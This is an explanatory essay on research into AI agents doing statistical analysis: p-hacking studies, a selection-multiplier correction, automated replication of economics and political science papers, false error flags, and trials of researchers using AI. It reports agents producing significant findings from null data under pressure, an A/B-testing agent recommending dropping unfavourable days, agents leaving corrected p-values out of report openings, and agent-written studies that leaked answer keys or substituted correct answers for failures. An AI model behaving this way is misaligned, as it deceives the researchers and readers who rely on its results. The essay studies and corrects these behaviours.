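Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, including Andy Hall, 2026) tests whether this extends to statistics. The researchers used four published studies that had found little or no effect, and varied the sessions across two agents, two framings of the research question and four kinds of encouragement to find something. They ran 640 sessions in total, enough for ten per combination on each study.

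Miao and colleagues report that standard prompts, and prompts that hinted at a direction for the effect, changed the agents' estimates only modestly. The agents refused plain requests to p-hack, but they complied when the prompt presented the same search as legitimate work, and their estimates became inflated.

The same thing has happened in companies' A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff with these tests. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from unfavourable days, to people who wanted a positive result. Some users also got it to justify dropping an inconvenient date by asking it to find a valid reason.

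The four studies that Asher and colleagues chose differed in how far their research designs let an agent push an estimate. An agent has fewer ways to move the estimate in an experiment than in an observational study, because random assignment leaves little to adjust for. An agent also has less freedom when it has to estimate one particular effect than when it may choose which effect to report. The modest shifts under standard prompts are therefore poor evidence about what agents do with open-ended requests.

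### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues gave their agents much more freedom. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary programme meant to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they told the agent that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and encouraged it to explore the data. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the control variables and which participants to include.

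| Agent's model | Datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

A test planned in advance would be significant in about 5% of these datasets. Luna's rate is what a researcher would get by reporting the most significant of 76 independent tests. Luna did almost as badly with real data from three published economics experiments, reporting a significant finding in 97% of datasets where Gunsilius and colleagues had shuffled the treatment labels or invented a treatment so that no effect was possible.

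An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs that Luna had written for this kind of task on fresh data with no effects. The programs gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as valid tests should, but Luna had picked them after seeing which ones gave significant results on the original data. The prompt also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss how it was exploratory, so an agent could report a false finding and still describe it honestly. But the prompt did not force a false positive, since Opus reported a non-significant result nearly half the time.

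Luna's logs from another task show how innocent the process can look. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the immigration data and a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to lead a policy brief with "the most compelling finding". Luna ran the same regression for each of the six policies and reported the one on unemployment because it had "the clearest negative estimate". It had earlier called looking at the other policies a "breadth check", and not a decision driven by results. All six estimates were negative. Luna did not look for one that would suit the think tank, but selected the strongest result even though it went against the client's views.

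Some agents simply misread p-values. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested agents on data in which the supposed cause had nothing to do with the outcome. When agents still said the two were related, it was nearly always because they had tried several models and trusted the most significant result, or because they had misunderstood significance, for instance by treating a high p-value as strong evidence. A corrected p-value would not fix that misunderstanding.

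### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often try to correct for the number of tests they have run. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method treats the smallest p-value the same way but is slightly less severe on the others. Both limit the chance of any false positive among the tests, provided the analyst fixed the list of tests before seeing the data.

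An agent's list is never fixed in this way. It contains the tests the agent happened to run, and other data would have led it to run others. Gelman and Loken described this problem in people who run only one test. Gunsilius and colleagues found an example in data on fast-food restaurants from a famous study of the minimum wage. Sol counted the 26 specifications it had tried and corrected for them with Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When they reran Sol on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. On the full data with shuffled treatment labels, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

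To be valid, the list would need to include every analysis the agent might have reported. It had only 26, while the reruns produced 129 different ones, so it was too short to guarantee a valid correction. Yet correcting for 26 tests was enough to make the finding non-significant, and correcting for 38 would raise its p-value from 0.027 to 1.

In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But the p-value the agents returned as their single finding was never the corrected one. The corrected p-value appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent. Someone who read only the opening would usually see a small p-value and might see no concrete reason to doubt it.

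### Deriving the selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction based on how much more often the agent picks an analysis when that analysis looks good. This correction doesn't require a list of tests.

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u. Let P be the p-value which that analysis would give on a random dataset with no real effect, and let S be the event that the agent selects that analysis. If the test is valid and the analyst planned it in advance, the probability of a p-value this small is

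$$\Pr(P\le u)=u$$

Readers see the analysis only when the agent selects it, so the probability they need is the one given S. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the reverse, gives

$$\Pr(P\le u\mid S)=\Pr(P\le u)\times\frac{\Pr(S\mid P\le u)}{\Pr(S)}$$

The fraction at the end is the selection multiplier, λ. It divides the probability that the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is u or lower by the overall probability that the agent selects it. Since the first term on the right is u, the corrected p-value is

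$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\lambda u$$

The minimum-wage example from earlier shows that this correction works. An analyst looks at teenagers and adults and reports whichever group has the smaller p-value. With no real effect in either group, the analyst picks teenagers half the time. Among datasets where the p-value for teenagers is 0.05 or lower, the p-value for adults is even lower only 2.5% of the time on average, so the analyst picks teenagers in 97.5% of them. λ is therefore 0.975/0.5, or 1.95, and multiplying a reported p-value of 0.05 by λ gives 0.0975. This matches the 9.75% false-positive rate calculated earlier for this analyst.

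An agent that always reports the same analysis, whatever the data look like, has a λ of 1 and needs no correction. For Luna's finding on immigration and unemployment policy, Gunsilius and colleagues estimated a λ of 2.42. The correction raised the finding's p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, so it was still significant. If Luna had reported a p-value of 0.03, the corrected value would have been about 0.07, which is not significant. A result that was selected for reporting can therefore still be significant, though the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

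### Estimating λ by rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random subsamples of the original data to measure how often it would pick a given analysis, because nobody can work this out from the model's parameters.

For the immigration finding, each subsample contained every respondent from 16 of the 46 countries. Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's original code on each subsample and classed it as favourable if the p-value was 0.0123 or lower and unfavourable otherwise, stopping when they had 500 of each. A fresh copy of Luna, with the original prompt, then analysed each subsample from the beginning. After finishing, it wrote down its statistical model and the hypothesis it had tested, and only then compared them with a description of the original analysis.

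Luna chose the original analysis for 79 of the favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of the unfavourable ones (6.4%). If there were no real effect, only 1.23% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall chance of selecting the analysis would be 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or 6.52%. Dividing 15.8% by 6.52% gives 2.42. This calculation weights each group by how often it would occur with no effect, so it does not matter that each group held 500 subsamples.

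The subsamples must look like ordinary data to the agent. Resampling often draws the same record several times, and an agent might notice the duplicates and change its approach. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore drew each record at most once. They also updated the codebooks, because agents in early trials had noticed that the stated sample size was wrong and had spent time trying to explain it. The subsamples must also be fairly small, because the agent may have chosen its analysis due to a quirk in the original dataset, and a large subsample would probably share that quirk.

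Sorting the subsamples before rerunning the agent saves a lot of money. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Gunsilius and colleagues could therefore run the code on any number of subsamples and pay for agents only on the ones they needed.

### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on simulated trials in which the programme had no effect or raised employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points. The table shows how often Luna's finding was significant before and after the correction, with 240 reruns per dataset. For comparison, it includes a test of employment that a researcher had planned in advance.

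| Effect on employment | Planned test | Luna's own p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 5%, by design | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

With 640 reruns, the false positive rate was 5.1% when there was no effect, close to the intended 5%. It was 5.9% on the real data with fake treatments. The correction removes nearly all of the excess false positives, but it also misses half of the smaller real effects. Some of the results it rejects should be rejected, because in 12 of 99 datasets with the smaller effect, Luna had reported an outcome that the programme did not change. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters would do better to name it in the prompt and get the 78.8% detection rate.

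The selection multiplier keeps more real findings than the agents' own corrections. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. The finding remained significant in 30 datasets with Sol's own corrections and in 39 with the selection multiplier.

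Correcting a single p-value takes many agent runs. The immigration finding took 1,000, which would cost $1,680 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent and a longer task. This is cheap compared with a new survey, but it is many times the cost of the original analysis, and a paper with ten main results would need ten corrections.

### Selection in the minimum-wage data

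The restaurant data come from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study, one of the best-known papers in economics. It compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna to analyse the same data with the same general design and report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify.

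Luna estimated that the minimum wage increase had added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's closest specification had given 2.30 (p = 0.055). The estimates differ partly because Luna, unlike Card and Krueger, left managers out of the employment count. In about 3,000 reruns, Luna chose its original analysis 12.6% of the time when the result was favourable and 7.2% when it was not. That gives a λ of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because λ is itself an estimate, Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an upper bound for the corrected p-value, which was 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

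The reruns also show that the choices responsible included how to measure employment (full-time staff, total headcount, or a count that gives part-time staff less weight) and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. The agents picked each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and in one case 12.6 times as often. But 39% of the reruns used Luna's original measure even when another would have given a more significant result, so the agents did not choose on significance alone.

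Two stronger models reviewed the reruns and judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound.

Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on this task, with a λ of almost exactly 1. It wrote that it would not lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data, because that would overstate the evidence. It also mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have been repeating a remembered analysis. But when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data and ran the model again, λ was still only 1.01. The same model, however, reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one dataset is weak grounds for skipping the check on another.

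### What the method assumes

The correction assumes that the p-value would have been valid if a researcher had planned the analysis in advance. An agent that repeated the night-poster team's Greenwich error would get a corrected p-value for the wrong comparison. The method also does not correct the agent's conclusion, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that an instruction can reverse an agent's verdicts while barely changing its estimates.

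The agent must also describe its analysis accurately and recognise when two descriptions match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". For the restaurant data, they had the stronger Sol check Luna's matches. Since agents sometimes misreport their own work, such a check seems worth the extra cost.

The agent's preference for significant results also has to be about as strong on a subsample as on the full data. The strength may differ when the agent responds to a weak pattern elsewhere in the data that disappears in a smaller sample. More reruns would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong λ.

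The agent must also pick the original analysis often enough for its frequency to be measured. This is a problem for prompts such as "find me something interesting", where every run may produce a different analysis. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, none of the 640 reruns repeated the original analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues counted those findings as not significant, which is cautious but leaves the size of λ unknown.

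The subsamples must consist of independent units. In the night-poster study, the unit would be a user, with all of that user's posts kept together. The method does not cover time series or spatial data. Users who reply to one another and affect one another's moods are not independent either, which could rule out much social media research.

For most researchers, the biggest limitation of Gunsilius and colleagues' method is that the prompt must stay fixed and must not depend on the data. For example, a user might ask an agent whether night posters are angrier and get a p-value of 0.40. The user suggests looking only at weekends, then only at people under 30, and finally asks for weekend posts by people under 30 who post about politics, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If the method reruns the agent with that last prompt, the agent will follow it exactly every time. The estimated λ will be 1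 and the corrected p-value will still be 0.03, because the user did all the selecting and the method reruns only the agent.

Other safeguards have to cover what the user does. The company in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* now audits finished sessions for requests to search across measures or time periods, exclude data after seeing the results, or extend a running experiment. The audit works only if every conversation is recorded. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, logs the agent's search and then evaluates the result on data not used in the search. In its example, agents looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts and found some that beat the original study's benchmarks.

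Held-out data protect against both the agent's selection and the user's, as long as nobody looks at them early or runs a second test on them. They also require no assumptions about how the agent behaves. But the search and the final test each get only part of the sample, which matters little with a million posts and a great deal in a comparison of 46 countries.

### Comparison with the agentic bootstrap

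The m-value of Miao and colleagues compares a result with other analyses of the same data, whereas λ compares an agent's choices across different datasets. Miao and colleagues find the range of possible analyses with a procedure they call the agentic bootstrap. A language model writes several researcher profiles, which hold beliefs for or against the hypothesis, except for one with no stated belief. Several agents work from each profile, and the software records every specification they try, including those they don't report. Other agents then review the specifications and discard those with major errors. The full set of specifications for the immigration question cost about $100 and can be used for any number of published results on that question, whereas λ has to be estimated again for each result.

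The middle 95% of these specifications ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who looks only at a confidence interval therefore misses most of the uncertainty on this question. Miao and colleagues suggest reading the p-value and the m-value together. A result with a low p-value and an ordinary m-value is robust. If both values are low, the result is statistically significant but depends on an unusual analysis.

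The two methods can disagree about the same result. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for Luna's immigration finding, which makes it unremarkable among 811 analyses by agents with various instructions. But λ showed that Luna had favoured the analysis when it was significant. Conversely, an agent that always makes the same unusual choice has a λ of 1, so its p-value needs no correction for selection, even though hardly anyone else would have got that result.

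The m-value also depends on which profiles the researcher includes. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration profile could fill the collection with strongly negative estimates. A negative result that had looked extreme would then look ordinary, even though the data and analysis were the same. The correction based on λ also depends on wording, but only that of the prompt the researcher actually used.

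The profiles may have little effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues had used, and got similar results. Of 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs, 13 found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration beliefs found a significant positive one. With the newer models Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief, although Luna still found something significant in nearly every empty dataset when the prompt asked for a finding. If agents with opposing profiles all run similar analyses, the agentic bootstrap will cover a narrower range, and ordinary results from human researchers may look extreme.

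## AI workflows run across whole journals and archives

When an agent can check an article for a few dollars, a research team can afford to check every article in a journal. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) downloaded all 4,452 available replication packages for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general economics journals. In their workflow, a language model reruns each article's calculations and compares the results with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

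A discrepancy is a difference between the workflow's results and the published ones. The cause could be a misprint in an appendix table, a newer version of the statistics software, a real mistake by the authors or a mistake by the workflow, so the total does not mean that 78% of the findings are false.

Long articles also give a checker more chances to find a mismatch. Suppose an article and its appendix report 300 numbers, and each has a 0.5% chance of not matching. The chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, which is also 78%. The article would be counted even if the other 299 numbers were right.

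*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist*'s account of a smaller exercise by Refine, a company that verifies research. Refine used several AI models to review 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and a human reviewer looked the papers over for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

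The figure of 3,460 will change, because Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the workflow as they learn from individual cases. They have mostly finished the computing for the articles, but not for the appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results. A company that sells AI models benefits from evidence that they find many problems in published work, so it would be useful for outsiders to check a sample of the flags.

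### Removing one unit from the data

Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much the published estimates in 1,908 articles depend on single units, such as one person, firm or country. Giordano and colleagues had proposed this kind of test and tried it on nine articles. In 963 of the 1,908 articles, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, so it more than doubled or changed sign.

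Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have failed this test, because average growth in its seven high-debt countries was −0.1%, but 1.2% without New Zealand.

The main result of the night-poster study would pass. Anger scores run from 0 to 100, so removing one user from a group of 500 can move the group's average by at most about 0.2 points, far less than the 3-point gap. But the article might also report a gap of 0.1 points among users over 60, with only 40 people in each group, and removing one of them could easily reverse it. A percentage change is large whenever the original estimate is close to zero, even if no conclusion depends on that estimate. The 963 articles therefore need a second look, mainly to see which estimate moved and whether the article relies on it.

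The workflow also looks for faster ways to do the original calculations. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy, through better programming or a better algorithm. This could make robustness checks practical where they were not before. A multiverse of 128 specifications takes 53 days if each one takes ten hours, but just over five days if each takes one hour.

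### Reproducing 384 political science studies

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, got a much more favourable result with a narrower check. For each year from 2010 to 2025, they sampled eight quantitative papers from each of three leading political science journals.

In their workflow, the language model, Claude, decides which step comes next and interprets error messages. Fixed programs do all the calculations, so the same version of the workflow always gets the same numbers from the same files. The workflow finds and downloads the replication package, repairs faults such as broken file paths, runs all the code and records every regression. It then takes each coefficient in the article's main regression tables and looks in the code's output for one that is identical after rounding. If too few match, it can try up to three rounds of repairs. A paper is fully reproducible only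 if every coefficient matches.

Of the 384 papers, 109 had no replication package and 24 depended on restricted data. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the other 251 (94.4%). In *Psychological Science*, Brodeur and colleagues' human teams, using different criteria, fully reproduced 58.2% of articles from the final data.

The appendix explains 15 unresolved cases, one more than the main text counts. Xu and Yang attribute ten to the authors' packages, usually because files were missing or restricted, and four to limits of the workflow. One was ambiguous. They concluded in only one of the 15 cases that the authors' code ran but gave different coefficients from the article's.

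A verdict below "fully reproducible" can therefore sound like a criticism even when the authors did nothing wrong. Xu and Yang give the example of a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia. The workflow matched 31 of the study's 35 coefficients in under four minutes. The other four needed survey data that the author had no right to share.

The 94.4% differs so much from the economics result partly because the two projects counted different things. Xu and Yang checked only coefficients in the main regression tables, not figures, descriptive tables or appendices. They did not require standard errors to match, so an article with a wrong p-value could pass. Some matches may also be accidental, because if an article reports 0.03 and the code produces hundreds of coefficients, an unrelated regression may also give 0.03. The workflow reduces this risk by using each coefficient only once.

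### What journal policies changed

In 2014, 27 political science journals, including these three, promised to require authors to make their data available. Some journals also ran the authors' code before publishing an article. The table shows the estimated share of all quantitative papers that were fully reproducible before and after each journal changed its policy in 2015 or 2016.

| Journal | Began checking results before publication | Before the policy | After the policy |
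|---|---|---|---|
| *American Journal of Political Science* | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| *Journal of Politics* | about 2021 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| *American Political Science Review* | about 2021 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| All three | | 29.6% | 79.8% |

Xu and Yang credit the improvement especially to checking before publication, but the table supports that only weakly. The *Journal of Politics* began checking about six years later than the *American Journal of Political Science*, yet its rate is only 3 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error. Xu and Yang also found that when a package and its data were available, the code nearly always worked, whatever the year. Most of the improvement therefore came from packages that authors would not have posted before, and a rule requiring authors to post them could explain that by itself. The study also had no comparison group of journals without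 such rules, so some of the improvement may reflect a general change in habits.

### Rebuilding finance results from the source databases

Many finance articles have no public package, but their data often come from databases that other researchers can use. Schwartz and colleagues cite a project by Muravyev (2026) in which an AI pipeline used these databases to rebuild the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals. The pipeline then re-estimated 1,005 of these results on data from after the original sample period.

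The later data, like held-out data, could not have influenced the original choice of specification. A result that disappears in the later data may have come from p-hacking, or it may have been true at the time and then faded, for instance because investors read the article and traded on it.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, tested robustness on a similar scale. They studied 324 papers that use natural experiments, which are events that affect some firms or people but not others, such as American regulators changing the short-selling rules for some stocks. Agents rebuilt the data for nearly every paper, tried to reproduce its main estimate and listed the defensible alternative specifications. A separate agent settled the list before anyone estimated any of them. The typical paper had 192 specifications.

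The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates for which a paper claimed a positive or negative effect. On average, 25% of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. That is more than the roughly 5% that would do so if there were no effect, but much less than a reader of the original articles would expect.

Some of the failures probably don't reflect flaws in the papers. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the papers, and for 77 they had to substitute other data for at least one source. Their success rate in reproducing the main estimate was 46 percentage points higher when they had the authors' materials, though authors who share their files may also be more careful. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the agents can make mistakes that the later checks miss.

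The papers that the agents reproduced are better evidence about robustness, because a failed rebuild cannot explain their results. For these papers, the original specification supported the published claim in 81% of cases when Gao and Xiao calculated significance with their own method. Changing one choice lowered the figure to 64%, and changing three or more lowered it to 47%. Gao and Xiao do not think a credible study must survive every defensible specification, since some add noise and can hide a real effect.

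### Linking reported numbers to output files

A team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, studied agents that did original research as well as checking it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the experiment. Over twelve weeks, agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code, which is often impossible for claims about society.

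The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. When other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output, they reproduced every claim they tested. Such a ledger makes it hard to invent a result or copy one from an article without leaving a trace. In the night-poster study, it would show which file contained the 3-point gap, but not that the code had treated Greenwich time as local time.

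Finding that kind of mistake requires reading the code. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees, which produced 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each. At one point, the referees stopped working because their credit had run out, and the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. All three had a serious fault:

- In the first, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
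- In the second, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The third fault shows the ledger's limit most clearly, because the reported number could have matched the output file. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significantly better than chance.

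Referees who read only the text did worse. They caught the fault in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the problem. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The referees had called 156 of these criticisms major, but only 77 of those overturned the study's main conclusion.

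The agents were also poor at interpreting their own results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. This error can occur even when every number in the abstract is correct and traceable to a file.

### False flags

A mistaken AI check can damage a researcher's reputation. In November 2026, a widely shared post said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The computer scientist Greg Durrett asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, to look at a few of them. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own. The first on the list concerned a paper that said its simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought this wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error, even though he had co-written a paper critical of the same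 claim. He looked at only a few papers he already knew, so his review cannot give an overall error rate, but it shows that nobody had checked the list properly before publishing it.

Even a very sensitive checker can produce mostly false flags. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how often AI checkers found a known error in public policy studies. The best model found 99% of the errors when each paper had one, and did less well when papers had more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles contain a serious error, and a checker flags 99 of them but also wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the 900 sound articles. Only 99 of the 279 flagged articles, or 35%, then contain a serious error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the checkers' confidence scores were too unreliable to decide which flags could skip human review.

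Some projects leave the final decision to another AI agent. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website about the two economists, lists 2,035 "problems" in 138 papers. Two AI models audited each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute their objections and graded those that remained. The site describes no step in which a human expert reviews the objections or the economists reply. One "moderate" problem is that a paper compares people's savings at different ages, assuming that they would otherwise have looked the same. Many causal studies need such an assumption, and it is an error only if it is false. Cowen (2026) repeated the totals in a blog post with the same title as the website, but readers can't tell from them how many of the problems are like this one.

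A third agent may help remove careless objections, but it may share the auditors' blind spots, as did the alphaXiv agents that ran on the same family of models.

Who should judge a flag depends on the alleged problem. If a table does not match the output of the authors' code, a journal's data editor can settle it by rerunning the code. If the objection concerns a causal assumption or a measure of anger, the judge must know the subject and have read the authors' reply. Xu and Yang likewise leave research design and measurement to human-led replication groups. In either case, the accuser should send the authors a script that demonstrates the problem, where possible, before publishing anything. If a journal runs the check before publication, the authors can answer a false flag by email without damage to their reputation.

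Resolving one simple flag from each of the 3,460 economics articles, at two hours each, would take nearly 7,000 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work. Experts could instead check a random sample of 200 flags to estimate the share that are correct to within about 7 percentage points. It would be unfair to publish the remaining flags alongside the authors' names before someone has checked them.

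## Randomised trials of researchers working with AI

Benchmarks measure what an AI agent does alone, but the number of errors that reach a published article also depends on how many its user catches. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its analyses and its user catches 60% of these. Errors then remain in 4% of the finished analyses. A better agent might make errors in only 5%, but if its users have come to trust it and catch only 10% of them, errors remain in 4.5%. Measuring how often users catch errors requires studying them at work, and a randomised trial can show whether working with AI changes what they do.

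### Reproducing papers with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. They also randomly assigned each team to one of three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves, and could run only the code it gave them. ChatGPT's main models at the time were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

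Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. An error counted as major if it could affect the claim under test, for example by changing the outcome variable. A robustness check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the study's method.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
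|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time, for teams that succeeded | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
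| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The AI-led teams did much worse than the other teams on most measures. The AI-assisted teams did not significantly outperform the human-only teams on any measure. But they had little room to do better at reproducing results, because the organisers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves with minor adjustments, and 94% of the human-only teams succeeded. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that AI had saved them time, although their teams took 11 minutes longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

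*AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites an audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 economics and political science articles, even though 85% of the 110 were reproducible.

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The difference is only just significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049), but the evidence is stronger after adjusting for differences such as the teams' software and experience (p = 0.006). On average, teams missed 85% of the errors that the organisers knew about. That share was only 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, which is well within the margin of error.

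One possible explanation is that people with ChatGPT relied on its account of the code and read less of the code themselves. The trial offers little direct support for this, since AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts tended to find more errors, though the differences were not significant. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues also suggest that researchers with a personal stake in reproducibility may have tried harder when they could not share the responsibility with an AI.

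### How much newer models change the result

The AI-led teams' 37% reproduction rate is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. ChatGPT could run Python, but the studies used Stata or R, so the teams often had to copy code and error messages back and forth. Current agents run the code themselves, and Claude Code reproduced 78% of the papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench. The two rates come from different sets of papers, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of progress. Even in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues thought 37% was high enough for a first automated pass over papers that nobody had the resources to check by hand.

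AI systems have also become much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the first reasoning models, in early 2025, found about 30% of the known errors in policy papers. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and one found 99% in July. An AI-led team today would probably find far more than 0.23 major errors.

The comparison between AI-assisted and human-only teams is harder to update, because these benchmarks don't test people. A current agent might point out the errors that the AI-assisted teams missed. It might also lead people to read even less of the code, making them less likely to catch errors the agent missed or introduced. Finding out which effect is larger would require repeating the trial with current agents.

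### Six months with Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic began a trial with social scientists who did their own research and had not yet adopted coding agents. It randomly gave 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. By the end, the treated researchers had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

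The lack of extra papers may only mean that six months is too short, since projects often take longer than that to finish. The extra projects could become papers later, or researchers could abandon them.

Researchers with access were more likely than the control group to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%). These differences are modest because the control group could use AI too. The increase in AI robustness checks could mean that researchers tested their findings more thoroughly, or that they found it easier to collect favourable checks, as Sekeres's model predicts when checks take little effort. Telling which would require seeing the checks they ran but did not report.

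Random assignment matters because people who choose to adopt agents differ from those who don't. In Anthropic's baseline survey, regular users of coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The trial found no such increase among people randomly given access. Much of the 75% difference may therefore reflect who adopts agents early, though regular users may also have had more time to learn to use them.

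Anthropic was studying its own product. It also donated the accounts, according to MIT's notice inviting social scientists to what appears to be the same study. People who receive a free subscription may be inclined to report good results, and they can easily overstate the number of projects they started because they can decide what counts as a start. But Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish the finding about papers, which makes that finding more credible.

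### What an AI grader can show about quality

Anthropic also had a language model grade the quality of research, and work by people who had already adopted agents scored higher than work by those who hadn't. This doesn't show that agents improve research, because people chose whether to use them, and better researchers may have adopted them first.

Comparing the randomised groups would remove that problem, but the grader might still reward AI-assisted papers for their presentation. If an agent rewrote the night-poster article more clearly and added five robustness checks, a grader that saw only the article might score it higher, even though the timestamps were still in Greenwich time.

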